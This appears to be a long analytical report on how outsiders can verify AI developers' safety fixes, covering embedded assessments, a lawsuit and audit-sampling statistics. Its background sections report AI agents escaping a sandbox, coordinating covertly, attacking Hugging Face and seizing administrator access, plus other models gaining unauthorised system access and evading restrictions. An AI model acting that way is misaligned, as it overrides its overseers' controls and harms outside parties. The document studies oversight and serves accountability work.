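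Apollo also contributes to system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, it compared the new model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models used for comparison. Such a test could reveal that a new version had become much worse, but it can't show that a particular defect has been fixed, because a model that kept every fault of the previous one would also pass.

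In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found some degree of flattery in most of the models and had concerns about OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When OpenAI published its results, it said that GPT-5, which it had since released, was substantially better on flattery and resistance to misuse. Anthropic's tests did not include GPT-5, as Mezha.Media's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* notes, so only OpenAI vouched for the improvement.

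In October 2026 the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in an internal OpenAI safeguard. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected production, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### After the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to a summary by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. They stole Hugging Face's internal credentials and copied several of its private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to systems inside OpenAI.

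OpenAI's response included stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments, and significantly more resources for stepping in quickly when a model misbehaves, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI uses AI to sort almost all initial alerts before human analysts see them, and to search its systems for excessive permissions and other routes an attacker could use. Some detections trigger limited automatic responses, but people remain responsible for high-impact decisions.

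Most of these measures are ongoing programmes, which makes them hard to audit as fixes. An auditor can't confirm that OpenAI has made a control "more robust" until someone states what the control must now prevent. The claim about isolation would be easier to test. The auditor could put equally capable agents in the new environment, give them a similar task using a harmless decoy in place of a real company, and see whether any reaches a system outside the environment.

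OpenAI published results showing that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure dropped by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the setup used for the public version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is useful to ChatGPT's users, but it compares two configurations and doesn't test the internal one, where the breach began, before and after its repairs.

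JFrog, a software supplier to OpenAI, was responsible for some of the repairs. OpenAI reported previously unknown flaws to JFrog, which announced its response in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model*. Speed matters while attackers could be using a flaw, but it is poor evidence that a patch works. Microsoft's failed 2019 patch for Internet Explorer, for example, would have worked no better if it had been released sooner. Outsiders can check JFrog's repairs more easily than OpenAI's, because customers can test the patched software without JFrog's help, while OpenAI's research environment is open only to people OpenAI lets in.

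OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigate the breach. They began with two days on site and ended with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Their task was to explain what the agents in the breach had done, so their report is better evidence about the causes than about the repairs. The pilot that METR and Redwood reported in October covered the safeguard as it stood on and before 21 July, so it doesn't show whether the repairs worked. Neither Mother Jones nor the Los Angeles Times mentions an outside test of any repair that OpenAI made after the breach.

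On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. "Improving our alignment and security efforts", a post it published in August, described changes it had made over the past month. Anthropic also said it was planning an independent review with METR. By October, METR was investigating the incidents, according to Tom's Guide. Until METR reports, the evidence for the changes is Anthropic's own account. METR's review may also examine what went wrong without testing the changes.

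Testers can also have defects to fix. On 29 July Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests on AI models, told OpenAI that a misconfigured test environment had given models access to the internet. One model had broken into a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular said that the issues were no longer active and that it had added safeguards. Irregular found and repaired the fault itself, and declared it closed before finishing its audit. OpenAI does not name anyone who tested the repair.

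### What the assessors of autumn 2026 may do

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. These evaluators could be very good at checking fixes, because they would be near the records and the engineers and could retest a model after each change.

Anthropic announced on 18 September that it had chosen the consulting company Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI systems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. The table lists what the companies and assessors announced.

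| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Two reports, after any redactions; Apollo may explain how these affect its conclusions |
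| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Findings, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
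| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some lessons for the public |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Comparable to an employee's | No settled standard |

None of OpenAI's access lists mentions a register of known defects. Apollo's list comes closest because it includes records of changes to training, which could be read alongside flagged behaviour to see whether fewer problems followed a change. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, so it could decide to look for an old defect there. Without a register, both would still be working from incidents and records. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Accenture may be better placed, since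 Anthropic says embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. But Anthropic also says there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see.

The announced terms don't include a right to come back and test a fix, but Transluce may have the best opportunity to do so. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks on site, and the two organisations intend to follow this with about eight more weeks in early 2027. The stated aims of the second visit are to get broader access and examine how test results affect decisions to release models. But if Transluce finds gaps in OpenAI's tests on the first visit, it could use the second to check whether OpenAI has filled them.

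In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible when a report could help attackers, but it also means that the public may first hear of a defect together with the developer's assurance that it is fixed, as happened in October. Assessors could use the delay to retest the fix, which would probably be the cheapest improvement to the arrangements.

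#### Conversations and redactions

Assessors can learn of defects missing from the register by talking to staff, but OpenAI restricts these conversations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

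Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, was the company's technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face breach. He argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get an employee's level of access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He is only partly right about checking fixes, because a narrow job can be enough to test one known fix, although someone has to be free to choose which one.

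Redaction terms vary more than access terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four developers, stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In the pilot reported in October, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times.

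Apollo negotiated better terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though it agreed not to hide data merely because it could look bad. Under these terms, readers could at least tell which fixes Apollo had tested and which it had been unable to test.

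#### Payment and scope

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes a public letter that more than 100 AI researchers signed on the day of the evaluation announcement. The signatories asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture appears to fail.

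METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR was not paid for its recent evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

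By early December, one of the assessments was in dispute. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had taken the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). If Meinke is right, even an excellent report from Apollo would leave most of OpenAI's models and fixes unexamined.

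### Who could require proof of a fix

OpenAI connects its embedded assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in autumn 2026. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. These could well include retesting repaired controls. But the accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. An assessor who wanted to retest a fix would still need the developer's consent.

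A court could go further. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". His office says the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

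OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since the Hugging Face breach the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

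Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. If the state wins and the judge orders specific changes, OpenAI may have to show that it has made them. It could satisfy an order to "strengthen safeguards" by listing new programmes, but it would need evidence that its fixes work if the order named the failures to prevent and who must test for them.

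## How a sample supports a conclusion about all fixes

Even if a court named the failures that OpenAI had to prevent, someone would still have to check the fixes, and a large developer may have closed hundreds of findings. In the invented case, checking one fix took several hundred graded conversations per round and up to 20 hours of a skilled attacker's time. An auditor who can check only a few dozen fixes this way has to use them to draw conclusions about the rest.

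Financial auditors can't inspect every payment, so they check whether a sample of them have proper approval and draw conclusions about the rest. Closed findings can be sampled in the same way, because once the auditor has set a pass rule, each fix either meets it or doesn't. The main difference is that a developer can undo an old fix by retraining the model, whereas past payments don't change.

### The rules for financial auditors

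In the United States these rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), often with national additions. The Irish version of the sampling rules is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022).

The population is the full set of items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, and the sample has to come from that set. Closed findings and the backlog are separate populations, so a perfect result for closed findings is no evidence about the backlog.

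In a random sample, every item in the population has a known chance of selection, which lets the auditor calculate how far the sample's result may be from the population's. ISA 530 also allows haphazard selection, in which auditors pick items without a system and try to avoid bias, but not for statistical sampling. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a 2023 review of seven large firms by Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, found several audits whose papers recorded a random sample when the team had chosen haphazardly. For safety fixes, the auditor should freeze a copy of the register and have a computer draw the sample from it, so that the developer can't learn beforehand which fixes will be selected and give them extra attention.

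The tolerable rate is the highest failure rate the auditor will accept. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives 5% or less as a reasonable rate for an auditor who relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more for one who also has other evidence. Those figures are for financial controls, and an auditor of safety fixes would have to justify a different rate for each kind of defect. Confidence is the chance that the sample would have exposed the problem if the population of fixes had failures at the tolerable rate.

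Sampling risk is the danger that the sample differs from the full set of fixes, and a larger sample reduces it. Non-sampling risk, which a larger sample does not reduce, covers every other way to reach a wrong conclusion, such as choosing an unsuitable test or overlooking a failure.

Auditors may also choose items for a reason, such as their severity or a history of errors. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* allows this targeted selection but bars auditors from projecting the results to the whole population. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2025), such tests provide no audit evidence about the items left out. For example, when METR checked the six recommendations on gpt-oss that it considered most urgent, it learned nothing about how well OpenAI had carried out the others. Even if the worst defects are fixed, the other fixes could easily be poorer, because a developer probably gives the worst defects its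 best engineers and the most time.

Under ISA 530, an item also counts as a failure if the auditor can't test it, for instance because the company has lost the documents, and no alternative test will do. If the developer says a failure was a one-off, the auditor may accept this only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made it highly certain that the failure is not representative.

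The auditing standards are being revised, but not in ways that affect the arithmetic. A new version of AS 2315's paragraph on non-sampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026. In August, the IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, proposed changes to three of them, including ISA 500 on audit evidence but not ISA 530. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final texts.

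### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a register has N closed findings, of which D have defective fixes, and the auditor draws n of them at random. The chance that the sample contains no defective fix is

P(none defective) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric probability. The bottom line counts every possible sample, and the top line counts those that happen to avoid all the defective fixes. With ten fixes, two of them defective, and a sample of three, there are 120 possible samples and 56 clean ones, so the auditor would miss both defective fixes 47% of the time.

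If 50 of 1,000 fixes are defective, a random sample of 59 has only a 4.4% chance of including no defective fixes. So if the auditor draws 59 and all pass, either fewer than 5% of the fixes are defective or the sample missed the defective ones by an unlikely chance.

The size of the register hardly matters once it is large. If 500 of 10,000 fixes are defective, a random sample of 59 has a 4.8% chance of including none of them. For very large registers, this chance approaches (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of fixes that are defective and n is the sample size. The same formula underlies the limit for repeated trials of a single fix. Sampling saves less work in small registers. If five of 100 fixes are defective, the auditor would have to test 45 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

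The table gives the 95% upper limit on the share of defective fixes in a large population.

| Fixes drawn at random | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 93 | 3.2% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

An auditor with time for only thirty fixes could therefore say, at best, that fewer than about one in ten is defective.

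A single failure raises each limit by more than half. In a PCAOB example with 60 items and a tolerable failure rate of 5%, no failures is acceptable and two or more is not. The example doesn't cover exactly one failure, but the limit would then be 7.7% at 95% confidence, which is also too high. An auditor who expects a failure can draw 93 items and allow one. Similarly, two of the seven British firms raise the sample from 25 to 40 to allow for one failure when they test controls that operate many times a day.

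The auditor has to choose the sample size and the number of failures allowed before drawing the sample. Suppose an auditor draws 59 fixes, finds one failure, and then draws 34 more to try to meet the rule for 93, which allows one failure. This procedure gives the fixes two chances to pass. If 5% of the fixes are defective, it raises their chance of passing from 5% to 7.5%.

The 95% means that if at least 5% of the fixes were defective, a sample of 59 would include a defective one at least 95% of the time. The FRC describes auditors as taking it to mean a 95% probability that the accounts they tested are not materially wrong, which the calculation does not show. The probability that the fixes are good also depends on how good they were likely to be before anyone tested them, so a clean sample from a team known for careless repairs deserves less trust than the same sample from a careful team.

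#### Smaller samples because of other evidence

The British firms test between 10 and 60 items for frequent controls. If a sample of ten contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%, which would be a very weak result for safety fixes. Financial auditors can sometimes accept small samples because they have other evidence, and an auditor of fixes may want to do the same, relying on the developer's own tests.

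Auditors can easily give that other evidence too much weight. In an illustration of common practice, the FRC adds 60% confidence from tests of controls to 30% from a sample to reach the required 90%. The PCAOB's model multiplies risks instead. If the tests of controls miss a problem 40% of the time, the sample misses it 70% of the time, and their misses are unrelated, both miss it 28% of the time, so the combined confidence is only 72%. Reaching 90% would require 75% confidence from the sample. At a tolerable rate of 5%, that takes 28 items, compared with seven under the addition method.

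Even a sample of 28 may be too small for safety fixes, because the developer and the auditor probably miss some of the same defects. If both try only English prompts, they will both miss a defect that appears only in Welsh. The FRC's inspectors found that some audit teams had overestimated the strength of their other evidence and sampled too few items to support a conclusion.

### A plan for 1,000 closed findings

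Most registers mix very different fixes, so the auditor can do better by dividing them into groups, or strata, and sampling each separately. In this invented plan, the auditor tests all 50 critical findings and all 50 non-critical findings about procedure, since sampling such a small group would save little. The auditor draws 100 findings at random from each of the other two groups, which are much larger.

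| Group | Closed findings | Tested | Failed | Estimated defective | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, of any kind | 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other procedure | 50 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other model behaviour | 300 | 100 | 9 | 27 | 45 |
| Other software and infrastructure | 600 | 100 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 17 | 40 | 82 |

Each tested behaviour fix stands for three in the register, so nine failures become an estimate of 27. Each tested software fix stands for six. Adding the estimates for all groups gives 40 defective fixes in 1,000, or 4%. Dividing the 17 failures by the 300 tests would give 5.7%, which is too high because the auditor tested a larger share of the behaviour fixes, where failures were common.

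The auditor uses the hypergeometric formula to calculate an upper limit for each of the two sampled groups at 97.5% confidence. The chance that either limit is wrong is at most 5%, so the total of 82 holds with at least 95% confidence. This total is cautious because both groups are unlikely to be at their limits at once.

ISA 530 lets auditors project a group's results only to that group, and the company should likewise report each group's results separately. A headline of "96% of fixes work" would fairly summarise the overall estimate but omit the 9% failure rate among fixes to the model's behaviour.

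After the developer repairs the 17 fixes that failed, about 23 defective ones will remain among the 700 that nobody tested, and the sample doesn't show which they are. To find them, the developer has to either test all 700 or learn why the 17 failed and check the untested fixes for the same causes.

### Findings missing from the register

The 1,000 findings in the plan are only those that someone recorded. The PCAOB points out that auditors can't discover omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They look for unrecorded debts by checking what the company paid after the year ended, and for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents. ISA 530 also requires evidence that the population is complete.

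To find safety defects missing from the register, the auditor can compare it with incident logs, red-team reports (records of deliberate attacks by testers) and staff messages. Suppose the auditor draws 60 red-team reports at random and lists every safety defect in them before opening the register. The list has 90 defects, and 81 have a matching entry. The developer shows that two more appear under other descriptions, which leaves seven missing, or about 8%. The auditor should then test whether those seven have been fixed. They are likely to be less well fixed than the registered defects, because without an entry they had no owner or deadline, and nobody had a reason to fix them.

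Many entries in incident logs describe symptoms, so the auditor looks for findings about the defects behind them. For example, if an engineer stopped an AI agent that was trying to open a blocked website, the auditor looks for a finding about the agent's behaviour as well as one about the website filter. An entry may be marked "resolved" only because the engineer ended the session.

Staff messages are the hardest source to sample. Most messages in a random draw from a company's chat system would be irrelevant, so the auditor has to search for likely terms or have an AI model pick out relevant messages. Either method will miss defects that people described in unexpected words. Reading a random sample of the rejected messages gives a rough idea of how many were missed. According to Sydney Von Arx, the assessors at OpenAI have no access to such messages.

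All these sources belong to the developer, which could have removed something from each. Copies held by outsiders are better evidence, and the PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company alone. For example, if OpenAI let UK AISI see the register, the institute could take a day or two to look up every defect it has reported. The auditor should also compare the current register with older backups to see whether anyone has deleted findings, merged them or moved them out of the safety category.

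All of these checks will miss a defect that two engineers discussed only in person, and they may miss a careful cover-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the four assurance levels, says that only the highest can rule out significant deception. Below that level, an auditor can report how many of the known defects they found in the places they looked were missing from the register, but not that the register is complete.

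### Fixes that fail together

A single retraining run may be used to fix dozens of findings, and if the run went wrong, many of those fixes will fail at once. Whether this weakens the sample depends on how the auditor drew it.

If the auditor drew 59 fixes at random from the whole register, the 5% limit holds even when many failures share a cause. The formula does not depend on why fixes are defective, so the sample is as likely to include at least one of 50 failures with a single cause as at least one of 50 with separate causes.

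Convenience is what usually causes trouble. Setting up the tests for one retraining run takes effort, so the auditor might choose 12 runs at random and test five fixes from each. If all the fixes in a run succeed or fail together, those 60 tests contain only 12 pieces of information, and a clean result gives an upper limit of 22%, not 5%. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

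n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of items from each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than any two items) to 1 (identical). With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 60 fixes are worth about 20, and the limit is roughly 14%.

The IAASA standard warns against a similar shortcut, block selection, in which the auditor takes a run of neighbouring items. These tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere. If an auditor took all the fixes from one week in March, for example, the same few engineers would probably have written them against the same version of the model.

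Shared causes also matter when the company makes claims about the future. A random sample can show that few of the 300 behaviour fixes on today's list are defective. But if all 300 came from one retraining run, the company has tried its repair process only once, so that run's success is weak evidence that the next will go as well. The next run could also undo many old fixes at once. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For a sample of fixes, one such assumption would be that the model is still the version tested.

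Common causes can also help the auditor. If four of the nine behaviour failures in the plan came from the same run, ISA 530 suggests testing every fix from that run. This is often the quickest way to find some of the defective fixes the sample missed.

### The share of failures and the amount of risk

Suppose a register lists 1,000 fixes, of which 999 work and the other lets users obtain instructions for a dangerous substance. The failure rate is only 0.1%, but the company may be less safe than one with 100 broken fixes for rude replies.

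Sampling is poor at finding a single bad fix. If only one of 1,000 fixes is bad, a random sample of 299 has a 70% chance of missing it, and a sample of 900 still has a 10% chance. The auditor would have to test 950 fixes to have a 95% chance of catching it.

Financial auditors select items partly by size. They examine every item for which they won't accept any sampling risk, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the total error they can tolerate. For the rest they can use monetary unit sampling, which gives each pound or dollar an equal chance of selection, so a £1 million invoice is a thousand times as likely to be selected as a £1,000 one. This works because money has a common unit. Severity scores are a much rougher measure, and nobody can say whether one defect scored 9 is as serious as three defects scored 3 or three thousand of them.

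The plan for 1,000 findings tests every critical finding, so it follows the first of these methods. But the developer's staff decided which findings were critical, and they may have had a reason to grade some lower to avoid deadlines. If someone graded the split request as medium, it is one of the 300 behaviour findings that each have a one-in-three chance of selection. The auditor should therefore regrade the non-critical findings before drawing the sample. Reading an entry and estimating the possible harm takes minutes, while testing the fix can take days, so the auditor can probably regrade all 950.

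### Tests too weak to find bad fixes

The calculations so far assume that the test catches every defective fix the auditor draws. If it catches only half, the upper limit on the share of defective fixes doubles, so a clean sample of 59 gives a limit of about 10%.

Rerunning the original failure is much worse than that at detecting faulty fixes. In the PatchBench experiment, 40.8% of the best agent's patches were faulty, but only 2.8% failed to stop the reported crash, so the rerun caught about 7% of the faulty patches. With such a test, 59 clean results would be compatible with up to 72% of the fixes in the register being defective. A rerun will usually do better on ordinary repairs, but there is no reason to expect it to do well enough.

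Testing more fixes doesn't make up for a weak test. If 100 of the 1,000 fixes were defective, rerunning the original failure for all 1,000 would find about seven of the defective ones. A thorough test of 59 random fixes would find about six and also give the auditor a fair estimate of how many remain. The PCAOB says that more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence".

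Reading the developer's test records has the same weakness as the tests themselves. Reperformance, in which the auditor repeats the check independently, is better, but for behaviour fixes the auditor also needs to test new variants.

A zero-failure rule can also reject a fix that is well within its target, as with the split request. If the auditor counted each such result as a defective fix, the estimate of defective fixes across the whole register would be far too high, so the auditor needs a pass rule that good fixes will nearly always meet.

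### When to test every fix

An auditor who tests every item has no sampling risk. The PCAOB says this may be suitable when there are few items and each is large, when the risk is significant and no other way of selecting items gives enough evidence, or when the auditor can automate the test and apply it to the whole population. Critical findings meet the first or second condition. Automation is making the third condition much more common.

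Software fixes are the easiest to check. If each finding comes with a test that a computer can run, checking 600 of them may take a night. Behaviour fixes take longer to check. Testing 300 of them with 300 conversations each produces 90,000 conversations, and a person who needed two minutes to grade each one would take 3,000 hours. An AI grader could finish far sooner, but any blind spot it has will affect every finding, so an auditor has to check a random sample of its grades by hand, including some of the passes.

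Financial auditors disagree about how far automated analysis should replace sampling. One firm in the FRC's review imagined a future in which sampling would be a last resort, while others still relied on it for most audits, partly because some clients' data was too poor for automated analysis. Regulators haven't settled the role of AI in audits either. According to the SEC, the PCAOB's 2024 amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically address the use of AI.

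Sampling remains the better choice when a good test takes a lot of skilled labor. Giving a skilled attacker 20 hours on each of 1,000 fixes would take one person more than ten years. Most auditors would do better to combine the two methods by running an automated test on every fix, then giving the more laborious test to a random sample of those that pass. Suppose 920 of the 1,000 pass the automated test, and skilled attackers then try to break a random sample of 59 and break none. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 44 of the 920 are defective in ways the attackers would have found. If the attackers do break some, the auditor learns what the automated test is missing and can improve it before running it on every fix again.

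This combination also suits models that change often. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures automated wherever feasible, so that auditors can monitor fast-changing systems continuously. The developer can run the automated part on every new version before release, which would catch an old defect that retraining has brought back, even if its fix was never sampled. The auditor can repeat the labor-intensive part after major changes, drawing a new random sample each time so that the developer can't prepare for it.

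## Whether visible corrections say anything about the rest

A random sample can support conclusions about fixes that nobody has tested. But outsiders mostly hear about a fix because the developer announced it or because an accident put it in the news. When those fixes turn out to be good, it is natural to think better of everything else in the register. A developer or an auditor might argue like this:

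1. The fixes that someone checked are sound.
2. They came from the same process as the developer's other fixes.
3. That process also governs the findings that the developer has deferred.
4. So the backlog is under control.

People do treat a visible correction as evidence of how a developer handles its other defects, though they seldom set the argument out in full. OpenAI once paused an internal model that kept getting round its restrictions. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thought it "bodes quite well for safety" that the company had withdrawn a well-loved system even though this slowed its own progress somewhat. He has a point, because a decision that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of a company's priorities than one that doesn't. But OpenAI had already noticed this problem, and its staff cared about the system, so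 the pause is weak evidence of how the company handles defects that hardly anyone knows of.

Even if a competent auditor tested the visible fixes as thoroughly as the split request and they all passed, we would still need a reason to draw conclusions from those fixes about the others, and from the others about the backlog.

### Why visible fixes are different

Public attention affects how much work goes into a fix. The Hugging Face breach led to a technical report, an independent report and a lawsuit, so OpenAI has strong reasons to fix its causes well. An engineer fixing the cause of one of the obscure incidents in California's complaint is under much less pressure.

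The company also influences which incidents become visible. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted messages containing "high-level descriptions of select security incidents". No court has tested that claim, and OpenAI describes its response to the breach as transparent. If the complaint is right, even investigators with subpoena power have mostly seen incidents that the company selected.

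A developer with a public failure will probably give the repair to its most experienced engineers. While they work on it they can't work on anything else, so a very good visible fix may mean that fixes nobody is watching are done later or less well.

Some fixes are also easier to demonstrate. A company can show a corrected download permission in a minute, but a fix for deception is visible only as a lower rate of deception over hundreds of conversations. Announced fixes are therefore likely to include a larger share of software repairs than the full register does. In the invented plan for 1,000 closed findings, 1% of the sampled software fixes failed, compared with 9% of the behaviour fixes, so a selection with a larger share of software fixes would look much better than the register as a whole.

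Engineers who know that an outsider will inspect their fix are likely to test it more thoroughly. The extra testing improves the fix but makes it a poor guide to the quality of work they expected nobody to check.

Selection bias is strongest when the developer chooses which fixes to announce after seeing the test results. Suppose a developer has made 100 fixes and only 50 of them work. It tests them all, announces 40 that passed, and doesn't disclose the other results. An auditor who retests those 40 will find that they all work, which is also what the auditor would find if all 100 worked. The developer need not intend to mislead anyone, because a cautious press office would also refuse to announce a fix that might fail.

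### A deferred fix has no quality to judge

Even if all the closed findings had excellent fixes, the auditor could not extend that verdict to the backlog. A deferred fix has not been made, so there is nothing yet that could be sound or defective. What exists is a severity grade, perhaps a reason for waiting, and perhaps a temporary safeguard. Three claims remain for an auditor to test:

- the developer was justified in deferring the fix;
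- it graded the severity correctly;
- the interim safeguard works.

All three can be false at a company whose other fixes are excellent, because the quality of those fixes has no bearing on them. Suppose the split request is still open, graded medium and due to be fixed in the next model, and someone is reviewing suspicious accounts until then. The grade may be wrong, the next model may be a year away, and the reviewer may work only on weekdays.

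Different people are also usually involved. Engineers write fixes, while managers with a release date to meet often decide on grades and postponements. Some deferred findings are open only because nobody ever made a decision about them. No process governed those findings, so the third step of the argument is false for them.

"Under control" is also vague. It could mean that every open finding has an owner and a deadline, that the backlog is shrinking, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor could check the first from the register in about an hour. Only the last would reassure the public, and it depends on all three claims about the deferrals.

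### Forty sound fixes among 1,000 findings

In a hypothetical register of 1,000 findings, a developer has closed 100 and deferred 900. It has publicised 40 of the closed findings. An auditor tests those 40 and finds that every fix works.

| Findings | Number | Tested | Soundly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and publicised | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Closed, not publicised | 60 | 0 | Between 0 and 60 |
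| Deferred | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | Between 40 and 100 |

The developer has therefore soundly fixed between 4% and 10% of the findings. At least 90% of the known defects remain, despite the perfect test result.

Drawing 40 of the 100 closed findings at random would have taken the same work and been much more informative. If all 40 had passed, the auditor could have said with 95% confidence that at most five of the 100 fixes were defective, and the range would have narrowed to between 9.5% and 10%.

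Neither version provides any evidence about how the developer graded the 900 deferred findings. To get that evidence, the auditor has to examine some of them. Suppose the auditor draws 60 at random and has two specialists grade each one without seeing the developer's grade, reproducing the defect where the written entry is unclear. If neither specialist grades any of the 60 higher than the developer did, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the developer graded at most 42 of the 900 (about 5%) too low.

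That result is useful, but if the developer has wrongly graded just one catastrophic defect as minor, a draw of 60 has a 93% chance of missing it. The result also covers only the grades. Auditors can use the same 60 findings to examine the reasons for deferral and the temporary safeguards, but each needs its own test.

### The Independent Foreclosure Review

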